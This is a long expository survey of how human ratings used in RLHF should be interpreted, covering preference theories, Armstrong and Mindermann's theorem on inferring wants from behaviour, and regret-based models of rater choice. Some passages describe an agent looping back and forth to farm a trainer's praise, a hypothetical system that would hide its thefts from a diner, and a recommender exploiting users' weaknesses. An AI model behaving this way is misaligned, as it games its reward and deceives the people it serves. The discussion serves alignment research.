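None of this supports the claim that ratings report raters' own views, because that claim requires raters to have views. The claim is most plausible for words such as "offensive", "funny" and "beautiful".

Suppose two raters read the same joke. If one says "I find this offensive" and the other says "I don't", both can be right, because each is talking about herself. If they instead say "This is offensive" and "No, it isn't", they disagree about the joke, and each can give the other reasons. The first might explain that the punchline depends on a word that is a slur in her home town. The second might then decide that she was wrong about the joke, but it would still be true that she hadn't found it offensive when she first read it.

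When raters answer "Is this offensive?" about a joke with a yes or a no, the stored answer doesn't show whether they were reporting their own reaction or judging the joke. Suppose that seven raters in ten click yes. If they were reporting their own reactions, 70% of them took offence and nobody made a mistake. If they were judging the joke, the result is evidence that it is offensive, and the three who clicked no may have missed something. The question "Would most people find this offensive?" calls for a prediction about other people's feelings, which a rater can get wrong.

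Even "I find this offensive" can be false, for instance if the rater is lying about her reaction to please an employer. So someone who thinks that ratings are measurements can accept that raters report their own views on matters of taste, and say that each rating measures the rater's reaction. But they can't then claim that the joke also has a correct label that every rater is trying to find.

Some researchers who study labelling also reject the idea that each item has one correct label. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites work going back to 2015 that treats disagreement between raters, which developers had treated as error, as a sign of ambiguity or different values. In the paper's own study, 20 Malaysians judged answers to 107 prompts about life in Malaysia. Three people saw each prompt and marked each of three answers as acceptable or not, with a short reason. On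 85 of the prompts (79%), a majority accepted at least two answers, so keeping only the top answer would have discarded one that most of the judges accepted.

The 79% is about what chance would produce. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers, and if they had approved answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more majority winners. The figure does show that people often find several answers acceptable, which a forced choice would hide, but their written reasons are better evidence that they had coherent outlooks. The study's opening example, which asks when Malaysia became independent, doesn't support the claim that raters report their own views either. Both 1957 and 1963 are defensible, because the Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957 and the larger country of Malaysia was formed in 1963. But the question is ambiguous, and once someone says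 which country they mean, it has a right answer that doesn't depend on anybody's view.

### Ratings as decisions

When a town council votes to plant lime trees along a street, the vote decides what the gardeners will do rather than describing the trees or the councillors' feelings about them. On the decision claim, a rating likewise decides what a chatbot will do. This explains the reader who votes against her own taste in limericks, and it raises the question of who has the authority to decide. The claim fits some raters better than others. Paid raters who apply a company's guidelines are mostly carrying out a decision the company has already made, and a user who taps a thumbs-up may not know that it could affect anyone else.

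The closest technical counterpart is older than RLHF. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, distinguish learning from preferences, where a person compares two behaviours, from learning from evaluative feedback, where a person watches an agent and responds at once to each action. Some early interactive systems used this feedback as the reward itself. If H₀ is the trainer's response to the first action, H₁ the response to the next, and so on, such an agent looks for the behaviour with the highest total

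H₀ + γH₁ + γ²H₂ + …

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later responses count. The agent doesn't estimate what the trainer meant by pressing the button. The presses take the place of a game's score.

Suppose a trainer wants an agent to fetch a key three steps away. She gives +1 for every step towards the key and nothing for a step back, and the task ends when the agent reaches it. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, walking straight to the key earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, while stepping forwards and backwards forever earns 1 + 0.81 + 0.66 + … = 5.26. An agent that treats her ratings as reward and maximizes the total should therefore never pick up the key.

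A designer can prevent this by setting γ to zero, so that the agent maximises only the next response and always steps forwards. Or the designer can treat a press as meaning that the action was better than what the agent usually does in that position. The standard measure of this is the advantage, which Zhang and colleagues give as the value of taking an action minus the average value of the agent's behaviour from the same point. On this interpretation, a trainer should stop praising a step once the agent takes it routinely. The agent would learn different things from the same presses in each version.

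A designer who uses feedback directly as reward therefore still has to interpret it. This approach also fits the decision claim less well than it first seems to, because a decision has to be understood before anyone can carry it out. The trainer had decided that the agent should fetch the key, so an agent that shuffles back and forth for praise is disobeying her. RLHF combines the two approaches. Developers fit the reward model to ratings as though they were evidence, then train the system on the model's scores as though they were the goal.

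### Whether a rater can be wrong

The report view allows for most of the everyday mistakes raters make, despite the common complaint that it leaves them no way to make one. A rater who hits the wrong button hasn't said what she meant to say, and one who skips the second page of an answer has responded to something other than what she was asked about. On the own-view claim, a rating can also be insincere. On the decision claim, it can be a bad decision if it defeats the rater's purpose in making it.

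In interviews after the roulette experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic tried to persuade the 11 men who had reversed their preferences to change their answers. Six did so after a little persuasion. Three more changed theirs only when the experimenter explained how she could use their answers to take their points. For example, the student who priced the long shot at 550 and the safe bet at 400, but preferred the safe bet, should be willing to buy the long shot for 550, swap it for the safe bet, and sell that back for 400. He would lose 150 points, and the same trades could then be repeated. The other two men refused to change anything and insisted that their answers reflected their true feelings.

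Some of the nine who gave in may just have been going along with the experimenter, whose comments became more and more directive, rather than discovering what they had wanted all along. A person can also resolve a reversal by changing either the choice or the prices. Either change makes the answers consistent, so consistency doesn't show whether the original choice or the original prices were mistaken.

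The men's comments on their answers are more useful. One had priced a long shot by looking at the amount he could win. When the experimenter pointed out his odds, he said, "I'm afraid I wasn't thinking of the 7 to 29". He had overlooked a fact printed in front of him, and he corrected himself by a standard he already accepted, like the diner who learns that her table was stolen. Another man said that he used one model for choosing and another for pricing, that both were sound enough for betting, and that he wouldn't change them, and it is hard to name anything he had got wrong.

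On the report view, a rating can be wrong because of a slip, insincerity or ignorance, but a rater who is sincere, attentive and fully informed can't be wrong about what she wants. Anyone who thinks this kind of error is common has a reason to reject the view, but the gambling interviews contain no clear case of it.

### What there is to average

If ratings can't be right or wrong, it may seem pointless to average them, or to train a reward model to predict ratings for answers no one has rated. Averaging makes sense when each measurement is slightly off and the errors cancel out.

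On the own-view claim, an average rating is a forecast. If 70 readers in 100 take offence at a joke, about 70 of the next 100 similar readers probably will too, and a publisher may want to know that. The forecast doesn't imply that the other 30 were wrong, and extending it to new jokes requires only that people react to similar jokes in similar ways. On the decision claim, people count votes because they have to settle on something and want a fair way to do it. Extending the result to new cases is harder to justify here, because a reward model is in effect used to vote on millions of answers that no rater has seen, and raters who agreed to decide between two goldfish poems didn't agree to that.

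Zaller and Feldman give a reason to average people's answers even under the no-preference claim, which seems to leave the least to average. They imagine someone for whom 80% of the considerations in her head favour the liberal side of an issue and 20% the conservative side. If she answers from whichever one comes to mind, she gives the same answer twice only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but over many interviews about 80% of her answers will be liberal. If she thinks of three considerations each time and goes with the majority, about 90% will be. Averaging many answers, or giving her longer to think, brings out a steady tendency that any one answer might miss. Ghafouri and colleagues make a similar concession about AI ratings: if a rater chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, it can be reasonable to train on that as a weak preference. They wouldn't extend this to non-attitudes, or to variation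 that comes from wording or the order of the answers.

However, averaging reduces random error but not the effect of how a question is asked. A million more interviews about communist reporters would have made the 37% from one question order and the 73% from the other more precise, but would not have brought them closer together. Mixing the two orders gives a number in between that depends on how often the researchers used each. Similarly, with more data, the gamblers' choices would still favour the safe bet and their prices would still favour the long shot.

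Zaller and Feldman's account is a problem for the measurement view, because most of their respondents had no fixed position for a survey to find. It is also a problem for a strict version of the report view, which holds that there is nothing behind a response for training to recover. The teacher who wanted more spending in May and less in June cared about schools and disliked big government, quite possibly in both months. Those concerns existed before the interviewer called, and someone who knew about them could have predicted both answers. But they didn't form a preference about government spending until a question brought one of them to mind.

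## Views on which preferences are real but depend on interpretation

It would be odd to say either that the teacher's answers about government spending matched a preference she already had or that they were based on nothing. Writers who reject both descriptions have tried to work out what kind of thing a preference is. Economists and philosophers have argued about this for decades, because economic theory relies on preferences but no one can observe them directly.

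### Summaries of choices or causes of them

Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, describe two views of preferences. Behaviourists think that talk of preferences only redescribes what people do, so saying that a reader prefers rhymed poems just means that she picks them. Mentalists think that the preference is a real state of her mind, which helps to cause her choices. Dietrich and List are mentalists. They argue that treating preferences as real fits the best scientific practice, and compare preferences to electrons, which physicists also know only through their effects. They don't want descriptions of brain processes to replace preferences in explanations, so a mentalist can believe that the reader's preference is real without knowing where it is in her brain.

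A strict behaviourist treats a rating as part of the rater's preference, because the preference summarizes her choices and the rating is one of them. The rating may be unusual for her, but it can't misrepresent her preference. In a draft from November 2012, Dietrich and List define behaviourism more loosely, as the view that preferences are a way of describing how people are disposed to behave. On that definition, a single rating is evidence of what she would choose on other occasions, and it is poor evidence if she clicked the wrong option by accident.

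Mentalists hold that a preference is a mental state that causes a rating, and that other things can cause the same rating. A reader might click on poem A because it is on the left, or because she suspects that someone copied poem B. Her rating is then misleading evidence of her preference, even though she clicked where she meant to. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, a prominent mentalist, takes a preference to be an overall comparison that counts everything the person thinks relevant. On his account, a reader who loves crude limericks but votes for the clean poem is still following her preference, because her taste was only one of the things she weighed.

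Beliefs are a problem for behaviourists. The diner who gave a thumbs-up to a stolen table didn't know it was stolen, so her choice seems to reveal a preference only in combination with her beliefs. Johanna Thoma, who defends the behaviourist approach, concedes that economists must describe options as the chooser sees them, but thinks they can still treat preferences as patterns in choices. On this view, the diner approved a booking, so her thumbs-up is not evidence that she would choose a stolen table over no table. Francesco Guala rejects both the behaviourist and mentalist labels. He regards preferences as belief-dependent dispositions that different mechanisms can produce, just as glass and dry biscuits are brittle for different reasons. A rating would then be evidence of how someone tends to choose given her beliefs, and anyone who got those beliefs wrong would misread it.

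A behaviourist who could predict every choice a rater would make, in every setting, would know everything about her preferences. Developers can never do this, since they have only clicks from a rating page. Mentalism gives them a reason to ask what caused those clicks, because a liking for rhyme would carry over to other settings, while a response to the page's layout would not.

### A stance that people take towards each other

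In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong (2019) argues that attributing a particular set of preferences to someone is a stance, meaning an interpretation that somebody adopts for a purpose. He denies that the person's having those preferences is a fact about the world.

Armstrong borrows the word "stance" from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Taking Dennett's intentional stance towards a thing means treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want, and expecting it to act accordingly. This works well for predicting a Go program but not a planet. Armstrong's preference stance allows for an agent that is bad at getting what it wants. People also take it for a different purpose, which is to find out what someone wants so that they can help her get it.

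A description of someone's preferences can predict her behaviour and still be a poor guide to acting on her behalf. Suppose a machine predicts everything the diner does, including her thumbs-up tonight and her anger if she ever learns about the hacking. It could describe her as wanting an honestly obtained table and not knowing about the hacking. Or it could describe her as wanting a confirmation screen that doesn't mention theft, and getting one. Both descriptions fit all her behaviour, but a system that acted on the second would try to hide its thefts. Armstrong and Sören Mindermann have proved that choosing the simpler description doesn't reliably solve this problem.

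Armstrong thinks the first description seems obviously right to people because evolution gave them a capacity for empathy. They understand others by modelling them on themselves, and this works so well that the result feels like a plain fact. When people applied the same capacity to the weather, they came to believe in gods. "Thor is angry" is an easy thought for a human, though a full description of anger would be far longer than the laws of electromagnetism. Armstrong says that a superintelligent AI could predict humans perfectly and still conclude that they are fully rational, and that it "would not be wrong."

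If so, no interpretation is truer than another. Armstrong instead judges interpretations by how well they agree with the way people interpret themselves and each other. He wants AI systems to divide human behaviour into wants and failings as humans do, and he thinks this means giving them something like human empathy, because accurate prediction alone isn't enough. On this account, a rating is wrong if people would ordinarily count it as a failure to get what the rater wanted. The diner's thumbs-up is clearly wrong by this standard. The addict's good ratings for answers that feed his habit are harder to judge, because his friends and his dealer may interpret him differently, and Armstrong's standard gives no way to choose between their interpretations.

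The commenter whose remark had prompted the post found this hard to believe. He said that he preferred a happy life to one of pure agony, and that anyone who denied it was factually mistaken. He compared preferences to temperature. The number assigned to a temperature is arbitrary, and a scale can even give hotter things lower numbers, as Anders Celsius's original scale did, but some things are still hotter than others. Armstrong answered that an outside observer still wouldn't find any specific set of preferences in people, and that having them in a subjective sense is enough.

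The comparison with temperature works because people can tell hot from cold without a thermometer. People in agony have a similar check on their preferences, since it is hard to see how they could be wrong about disliking it. But a reader choosing between two goldfish poems may feel little either way, and may have to interpret her own reaction much as an observer would.

### Learning about a character in a story

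Wentworth and Lorell (2024) begin *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* by observing that people seem to learn about their own values. Someone may think he values power even if it does others some harm, then get the chance to gain it by hurting someone and feel much more squeamish than he expected. He may conclude that he would have felt that way all along and had been wrong about his values.

Wentworth and Lorell propose that people learn what they value from reward, meaning signals in the brain such as pleasure and disgust (not the scores of a reward model). On their account, the brain treats these signals as evidence of what the person values and revises its estimate roughly as people revise other beliefs.

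They then argue that the thing being estimated is a kind of fiction. They imagine a television showing a strange object that exists only in the video. A viewer can still recognise it from one scene to the next, predict that a shiny spot will still be there later, or discover a scratch on it. Similarly, Harry Potter doesn't exist, but the easiest way to make sense of thousands of pages and hours of film is to treat them as being about one boy. In the same way, they argue, a person's values exist exactly to the extent that a single consistent valuation gives a compact description of the reward signals in her brain.

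A small calculation shows how such a test could work. Suppose a reader hears 100 poems, half of them rhymed, and reacts to each with a flash of either pleasure or boredom. Recording her reactions individually takes 100 bits, one for each poem. If she reacts as a lover of rhyme would 90 times out of 100, the record can state that taste and then mark only the exceptions, which takes about 47 bits. Even if stating the taste takes another 10, the record is much shorter, so the taste counts as real. If her reactions fit the taste only 55 times out of 100, marking only the exceptions saves less than one bit, so including the taste makes the record longer. Wentworth and Lorell say that human reward signals might not compress well, in which case people who doubt that values exist would be right. Their post reports no measurements.

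Some readers of Wentworth and Lorell's work objected that values often change without anyone discovering anything. One said that a teenager who gives up a grand ideal hasn't found out what he had really valued, just as wine maturing in a barrel isn't becoming what it always was. The pair agree that values can change, and mention ageing and pregnancy as causes. Their test can distinguish a change in values from a discovery about them. Suppose the reader loves rhyme through the first 50 poems and free verse through the last 50, with the same exceptions. One fixed taste for rhyme fits half her reactions and saves no bits. Describing her reactions with two tastes and the moment of the switch takes about 74 bits (47 + 20 + 7), so by this test her values have changed.

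But a better description can show that an apparent change in preferences was not a change. One commenter gave the example of rats that dislike salt until they are deprived of it and then enjoy it, and suggested that the rats valued a balanced body throughout. The reply was that if this describes both phases more compactly, it is what the rats valued all along. On this view, whether a preference changed depends on which descriptions people have thought of.

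Wentworth and Lorell treat a drug rush as a fault in the signal, like a television screen that goes half blue, and think it reveals nothing about the person's values. A commenter pointed out that some users say the drug is hijacking them while others say they love it, and suspected that the difference depends on how they feel about being someone who takes drugs. In the discussion, Wentworth and Lorell's side accepted that someone who had observed everything in the physical world could still be somewhat uncertain about values.

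On this account, a rating expresses the rater's current estimate of her values. The rating is wrong if that estimate differs from the valuation that best fits her reward signals, either because she hasn't learned enough about herself or because something has interfered with the signals. Two sincere ratings from the same person can therefore differ in accuracy, which someone who holds the report view would deny. But developers record clicks but not the feelings behind them, so they couldn't check whether a rating is accurate in this sense even if the rest of the account were right.

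### Preferences that people build from values

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, accept that people have preferences but think that values explain them. A preference only ranks two options. It could be a readiness to choose one, a liking for one, or a judgment that one is better all things considered, and none of these includes the reason. Reasons draw on concepts such as humour, beauty and health, which philosophers call thick because they both describe and evaluate. Without the reasons, a machine has little basis for judging an option that no one has rated.

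In their model of a decision, a person judges the options by each value that seems relevant, then weighs these judgments against each other, if she can, and acts on the result. One of their examples is a choice between staying in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. She can easily say which country is freer and which is more secure, but she may be unable to say which is better overall. This doesn't mean she finds them equally good. If she did, a slightly higher salary abroad would settle the matter, and for many people it wouldn't. The Bradley-Terry model can't represent this. If she picks each country half the time, the model gives them equal scores, and any improvement to one must then raise its share of her choices above half.

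Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think most people misdescribe RLHF. Developers usually ask raters which answer follows the instructions better or is less harmful, not which they would like for themselves, and the raters apply that standard. Suppose a user asks for a four-line poem about a goldfish, and a rater has to say which of two poems follows the instructions better. If she picks a lovelier poem with five lines over one with four, her rating is wrong, however much she enjoyed the poem. On this view, ratings are fallible evidence of how well an answer meets a standard, not of what the rater wants. This account fits contractors better than users who tap a thumbs-up, and even contractors may answer from taste when asked about something else.

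If ratings are evidence about standards, developers may as well aim at the standards directly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should follow norms that suit its role, and that the people it affects should negotiate those norms. They suggest that a good assistant admits it doesn't know exactly what its user wants, leaves hard choices to her, lets her values develop without manipulating them, and respects other people. They still consider reward learning adequate for narrow jobs such as planning a trip, where people readily trade time against comfort.

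The stolen table shows how following the standards of a good assistant differs from following informed preferences. Most diners would object if they knew about the hacking, but some wouldn't. Such a diner's informed preferences would give a system no reason to leave the other customer's booking alone, but the standards of a good assistant would still require it to.

### What defenders of preferences can reply

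Defenders of preferences can answer much of this criticism, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues set out several of their replies. Defenders can treat values as parts of a preference, with a utility function that assigns weights to honesty and warmth. If a preference rests on ignorance, the system can aim at what the person would prefer if she knew more. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives a reason to think that machines could learn this much. People care about far more than their behaviour shows, but he argues that their values have a rational structure, so a machine can infer some of them from others.

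Another reply is that anyone who can't rank all her options is open to exploitation. Suppose the woman choosing between countries is offered a small bonus to stay at home. Since she has no preference between that and moving, she might swap it for the move, then swap the move for staying without the bonus, and end up worse off than she started. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer, following Elliott Thornley, that she can protect herself by never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down. This rule stops her from ending up at home without the bonus, and she doesn't have to rank the countries to follow it.

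A stronger reply is that the standards themselves seem to depend on preferences. If two groups want different rules for an assistant, it is hard to see what could settle the matter except what people want, or would want after thinking about it. In one of the paper's own examples, most users might say that they would enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving copyright holders a veto. They justify the veto by the respect that people owe each other, but they also say it could be a policy that everyone would prefer on reflection. In that case, preferences about rules would still decide what the system does.

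This reply makes it hard to do without preferences altogether, but it gives little support to ordinary ratings, because a quick choice between two answers is very different from a considered preference about how chatbots should treat copyright. It also leaves unsolved a problem that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues emphasize. When someone takes up a new way of life, her preferences before and after may be equally well informed, so instructing the system to follow her informed preferences doesn't settle which set it should follow. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that AI systems themselves help cause such changes, and that designers should focus on which kinds of influence are acceptable.

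### What alignment papers mean by values

Most papers on aligning AI with human values don't take a position on any of this. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers that treat values as a central concern. They selected these from 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite four influential papers, including Christiano and colleagues' work with robots and Atari games. Of the 94, 79% neither define nor describe what they mean by values, and 91% don't refer to any specific group whose values the system should follow. Preferences stand in for values in 82% of the papers, while 9% base values on principles.

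The choice of starting papers probably raised the figure for preferences, because the best known of them are about training systems on human choices. The figure for definitions is also less certain than it looks. At least two team members read each paper, and they agreed 75% of the time on whether it defined values. Two readers who answered "no" at random for 79% of papers would have agreed about 67% of the time. Smart and colleagues report overall agreement of around 85%, but their figures for the separate questions average about 70%. The readers agreed more often, about 86% of the time, on whether a paper treated values as preferences or as principles.

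OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, one of the four starting papers, is more exact than most about what its ratings represent. In a passage that Smart and colleagues quote, it describes the model as aligned to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly OpenAI's labelers and researchers, and does not claim to capture human values more broadly.

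## Whether choices can reveal the difference between a want and a mistake

A rater's choices can be consistent and still leave it unclear what she wants. Suppose she compares hundreds of pairs of chatbot answers and picks the longer one every time. She may want long answers, or she may want accurate ones and take length as a sign of accuracy. She may also want short answers and choose wrongly every time, or have no preference and click the longer one out of habit.

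All four accounts predict the same ratings, but they have different implications for what the system should write. If she wants length, it should write long answers. If she wants accuracy, it should check its facts and stop once it has answered the question. If she wants brevity, it should write the kind of answer she rejects. If she is only following a habit, it makes no difference to her what the system writes.

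Her ratings contain no evidence against the idea that she wants brevity but fails to choose it every time. Nobody would take that idea seriously, but the reason for dismissing it has to come from something other than her ratings.

### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this problem is general. They model a person using three mathematical objects. Her reward function R represents what she wants by giving every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1. Her policy π lists what she does in each situation. Her planner p turns R into π and contains all her skill, biases and ignorance. A pair (p, R) is compatible with her behaviour if p(R) = π.

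The theorem's assumptions favor a machine trying to work out what a person wants. The machine is given a full description of how her environment works and her whole policy, including what she would do in situations that never arise. It can therefore predict her behavior perfectly and has nothing more to learn by watching her. In the basic version, her action depends only on her current situation, though that situation can include her entire history. The planner can be any function from rewards to policies.

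The theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, since a planner can ignore the reward function and always return that policy. So even a complete record of what someone would do does not rule out any reward function.

Armstrong and Mindermann construct three degenerate pairs, which fit the behaviour perfectly but explain nothing, and each matches one of the accounts of the rater. In (p_g, R_π), the reward is 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, and the greedy planner p_g picks the action with the highest immediate reward. She is perfectly rational and wants to pick the longer answer. In (−p_g, −R_π), the reward is −1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, so she always chooses wrongly. In (p_π, 0), every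 reward is zero and the planner returns her policy regardless, so she picks the longer answer out of habit. The account in which she wants accuracy but mistakes length for it corresponds to the kind of pair people would call sensible.

Hedging doesn't remove the risk, either. Suppose a machine has to give her a long or a short answer, and each could be worth anything from −1 to 1 to her. If it always gives long answers, she could end up 2 points worse off each time than with short ones. If it flips a coin, she could still lose 1 point on average, and no other rule guarantees a smaller loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general version of this result, that every rule risks a loss at least half as large as the worst rule does.

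### Why the simplest explanation isn't the sensible one

Scientists often have many theories that fit the same data, and they prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that choosing the simplest theory of a person's choices doesn't separate wants from mistakes. They measure a theory's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Applying the planner to the reward in any compatible pair gives the policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. But adding a few lines of code to the policy produces any of the degenerate pairs. For R_π, the program runs the policy and returns 1 if the action matches. If the shortest description of the rater's policy took 10,000 bits and the extra lines took 50, the degenerate pairs would take about 10,050. A sensible pair could hardly take fewer than 10,000, so it could at best roughly tie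 with them.

Simplicity can't even establish whether she likes or dislikes something. Any pair of reward and planner has an opposite, which reverses the reward and uses a planner that pursues the reverse of whatever reward it receives. The two reversals cancel out, so the behaviour is unchanged, and they add very little to the program. The account in which she wants accuracy is therefore about as simple as the opposite account, in which she wants errors.

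These results depend on the programming language, because someone could design a language in which a single character stands for the sensible pair. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a language in which a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign, are short. They also consider other measures of complexity, but counting running time doesn't remove the problem. Neither does limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward, because the habit account has the simplest possible reward and the greedy account has a very simple planner.

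They conjecture that sensible pairs are much more complex than degenerate ones, because a sensible pair has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment they mention, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The case against simplicity doesn't depend on the conjecture, because simplicity couldn't pick out the sensible pair even if both kinds were equally complex.

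### More data and better predictions

Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper on robots and Atari games, reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in a post on the AI Alignment Forum. He imagines a machine with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The machine has to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He calls this the easy goal inference problem because real machines have far less data and computing power, but he thinks it is still wide open.

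Christiano argues that researchers usually prefer whichever model predicts better, but a model that predicted the rater perfectly would pick the longer answer whenever she does. To make better choices for her than she makes herself, a system has to separate her mistakes from the rest of her behaviour. Predictive accuracy can't provide this, because an accurate model reproduces her mistakes too. Christiano therefore calls the model of error "the main affair". He makes an exception for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, where people are roughly rational and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. He doubts that this would extend to designing a city or running a company.

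In a post in the same series, Steinhardt and Evans show how a wrong model of a person leads to wrong conclusions about her values. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a machine that assumes she knew the opening hours will infer that she wanted a walk. In a longer example, Alice has nine days to write a paper and puts it off until the last day. Each day she can either work, which lowers her utility by 1, or relax, and the machine has to infer how much finishing the paper is worth to her.

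A perfectly rational person would write the paper on the first day or never. By day six, a model that assumes Alice is rational apart from random slips assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the paper. When she finishes it after all, the model attributes the whole sequence to randomness, and its estimate returns to about where it started. Given the same nine choices, a model that allows for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give immediate burdens far more weight than slightly later ones, never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

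Steinhardt and Evans argue that a model that is wrong about what someone wants can predict her choices better than one that is right. Suppose she spends 99 days on a dull task to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which she enjoys dull tasks predicts her behavior correctly on 99 days, while a model with the right goal but two details of her plan wrong is correct on 98.

More varied data would help in that case, because someone who enjoyed the task would turn down a shortcut. It wouldn't help with Steinhardt and Evans's example of Bob, a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if a universally effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the harm or expects to relapse. The theory that he values smoking predicts his behaviour in a wide range of imagined situations. But Steinhardt and Evans think an assistant shouldn't offer him cigarettes at random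 moments, and most readers will probably agree. They base that judgment on what they already know about addiction.

Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulated what happens when a system treats mistakes and wants alike. Each simulated user had five preferences and five weaknesses, such as a susceptibility to cliffhangers, and both affected whether the user finished a video. When a system knew both and tried to maximise finished videos, users finished 77% of the videos but were worse off than if they had done something else. When a system chose the videos users would prefer, they finished only 46% but were better off. Gorman and Armstrong could tell which system served people because they had specified which traits were preferences and which were weaknesses. A real company that only counts finished videos would choose the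 first system.

### Judging a clip by its rewards or its decisions

An assumption about raters can change the result without involving any dramatic irrationality. In the 2017 experiments, training assumed that a rater compares two clips by adding up the rewards within each one, a quantity known as the partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that raters judge regret, meaning how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best possible. If actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

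regret = V(start) − [sum of rewards in the clip + V(end)]

where V is the most reward that anyone could still earn from a given position.

Suppose an agent loses 1 point for every step and starts five steps from its goal. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the usual model predicts a 50–50 split. The clip that approaches the goal has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, and the clip that moves away has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The regret model predicts that 98% of choices will favour the clip that approaches the goal.

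Now suppose that 98% of real choices do favour the approaching clip. If we fit a reward model on the assumption that raters add up rewards, it must score that clip about 4 points above the other, so steps towards the goal come out as worth more in themselves. If we assume instead that raters judge by regret, an equal penalty for every step and a dislike of wasted effort can explain the same choices.

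If an agent gains 1 point per step instead of losing 1, it does best by never reaching the goal. But this change adds the same amount to any two clips of equal length, so under the partial-return model, choices between them can't show which reward is right. Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited choices generated by regret would identify a reward function with the same best behaviour as the true one, while choices generated by partial return sometimes wouldn't. Both proofs assume that raters choose as the model describes.

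To find out how people choose, the researchers hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge clips of a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and ordinary moves cost a dollar or two. The workers learned these payoffs, drove the van themselves, and then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing workers who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

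The regret model predicted the choices better, with an average loss of 0.57 compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. This means the regret model typically gave the option a worker chose a probability of about 57%, compared with about 54% for partial return and 50% for guessing. Both models led to nearly the best possible driving with about 180 preferences or more, but the regret model did so more often with fewer than about 90.

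This is good evidence that people look beyond the rewards in a clip, although the improvement in prediction is small. But the researchers could compare the models only because they had told the workers what each outcome was worth. A developer whose raters have their own tastes doesn't know what each outcome is worth to them or how they choose.

Later work has complicated the choice between the two models. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) shows that if raters judge regret but training assumes partial return, developers learn how much worse each action is than the best available one, and then use that as the reward. The paper investigates whether this explains why the usual assumption of partial return works so well in practice despite describing people poorly.

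The regret model also assumes that raters know how the environment works. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) shows that when raters have false beliefs about it, the learned reward mixes their goals with those beliefs, and the system does what would be best if the beliefs were true. Similarly, if a rater believes that long answers are accurate, the system may learn to treat length as her goal. *SP3O* (2026) makes the same criticism of the regret model's demands on raters and proposes a compromise between the two models. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) instead tries to get raters to conform more closely to a preference model.

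### How far modest assumptions go

Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility that machines can learn what people want. They think a machine would need normative assumptions to do this, and that it can't get them from observation alone. These assumptions are beliefs about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. Gorman and Armstrong give examples, such as assuming that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this isn't a good thing. They think a full list would be too complex to write out.

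A few plausible assumptions make some explanations of why the rater picks longer answers unlikely. If people usually do better than chance at getting what they want, she probably doesn't want brevity. If people who choose carefully usually want something from the choice, she probably isn't just following a habit, although a paid rater may be careful only for the money. She could still want either length or accuracy, and these are the two possibilities a developer would worry about. The developer could decide between them by assuming that few people want length for its own sake, but that would be assuming the answer that the ratings were supposed to provide.

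Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, gives this difficulty an exact form. In his model, the log odds of a choice (the logarithm of the chance of choosing an answer divided by the chance of rejecting it) are

log odds = η + βΔ

where Δ is how much better the answer is on careful consideration, β is how much attention the rater gives to that difference, and η is a pull towards one answer for some other reason, such as its length. Suppose she picks the longer answer 80% of the time, which gives log odds of 1.39. Perhaps the longer answer is better by 1.39, she pays full attention (β = 1), and length has no pull. Or perhaps the longer answer is worse by 1, she pays little attention (β = 0.2), and length has a pull of 1.59. The ratings are the same in both cases.

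If a developer assumes that η is always zero, the majority always picks the better answer in a pair, though the developer still doesn't know how much better it is. Even then, the usual training formula, Bradley-Terry, can rank the answers wrongly. In one of Xing's examples, A is better than B and B is better than C. Raters easily notice the gap between B and C, and 88% choose B, but only about 60% choose A over B or A over C. The majority is right about every pair, but the fitted scores still put B above A.

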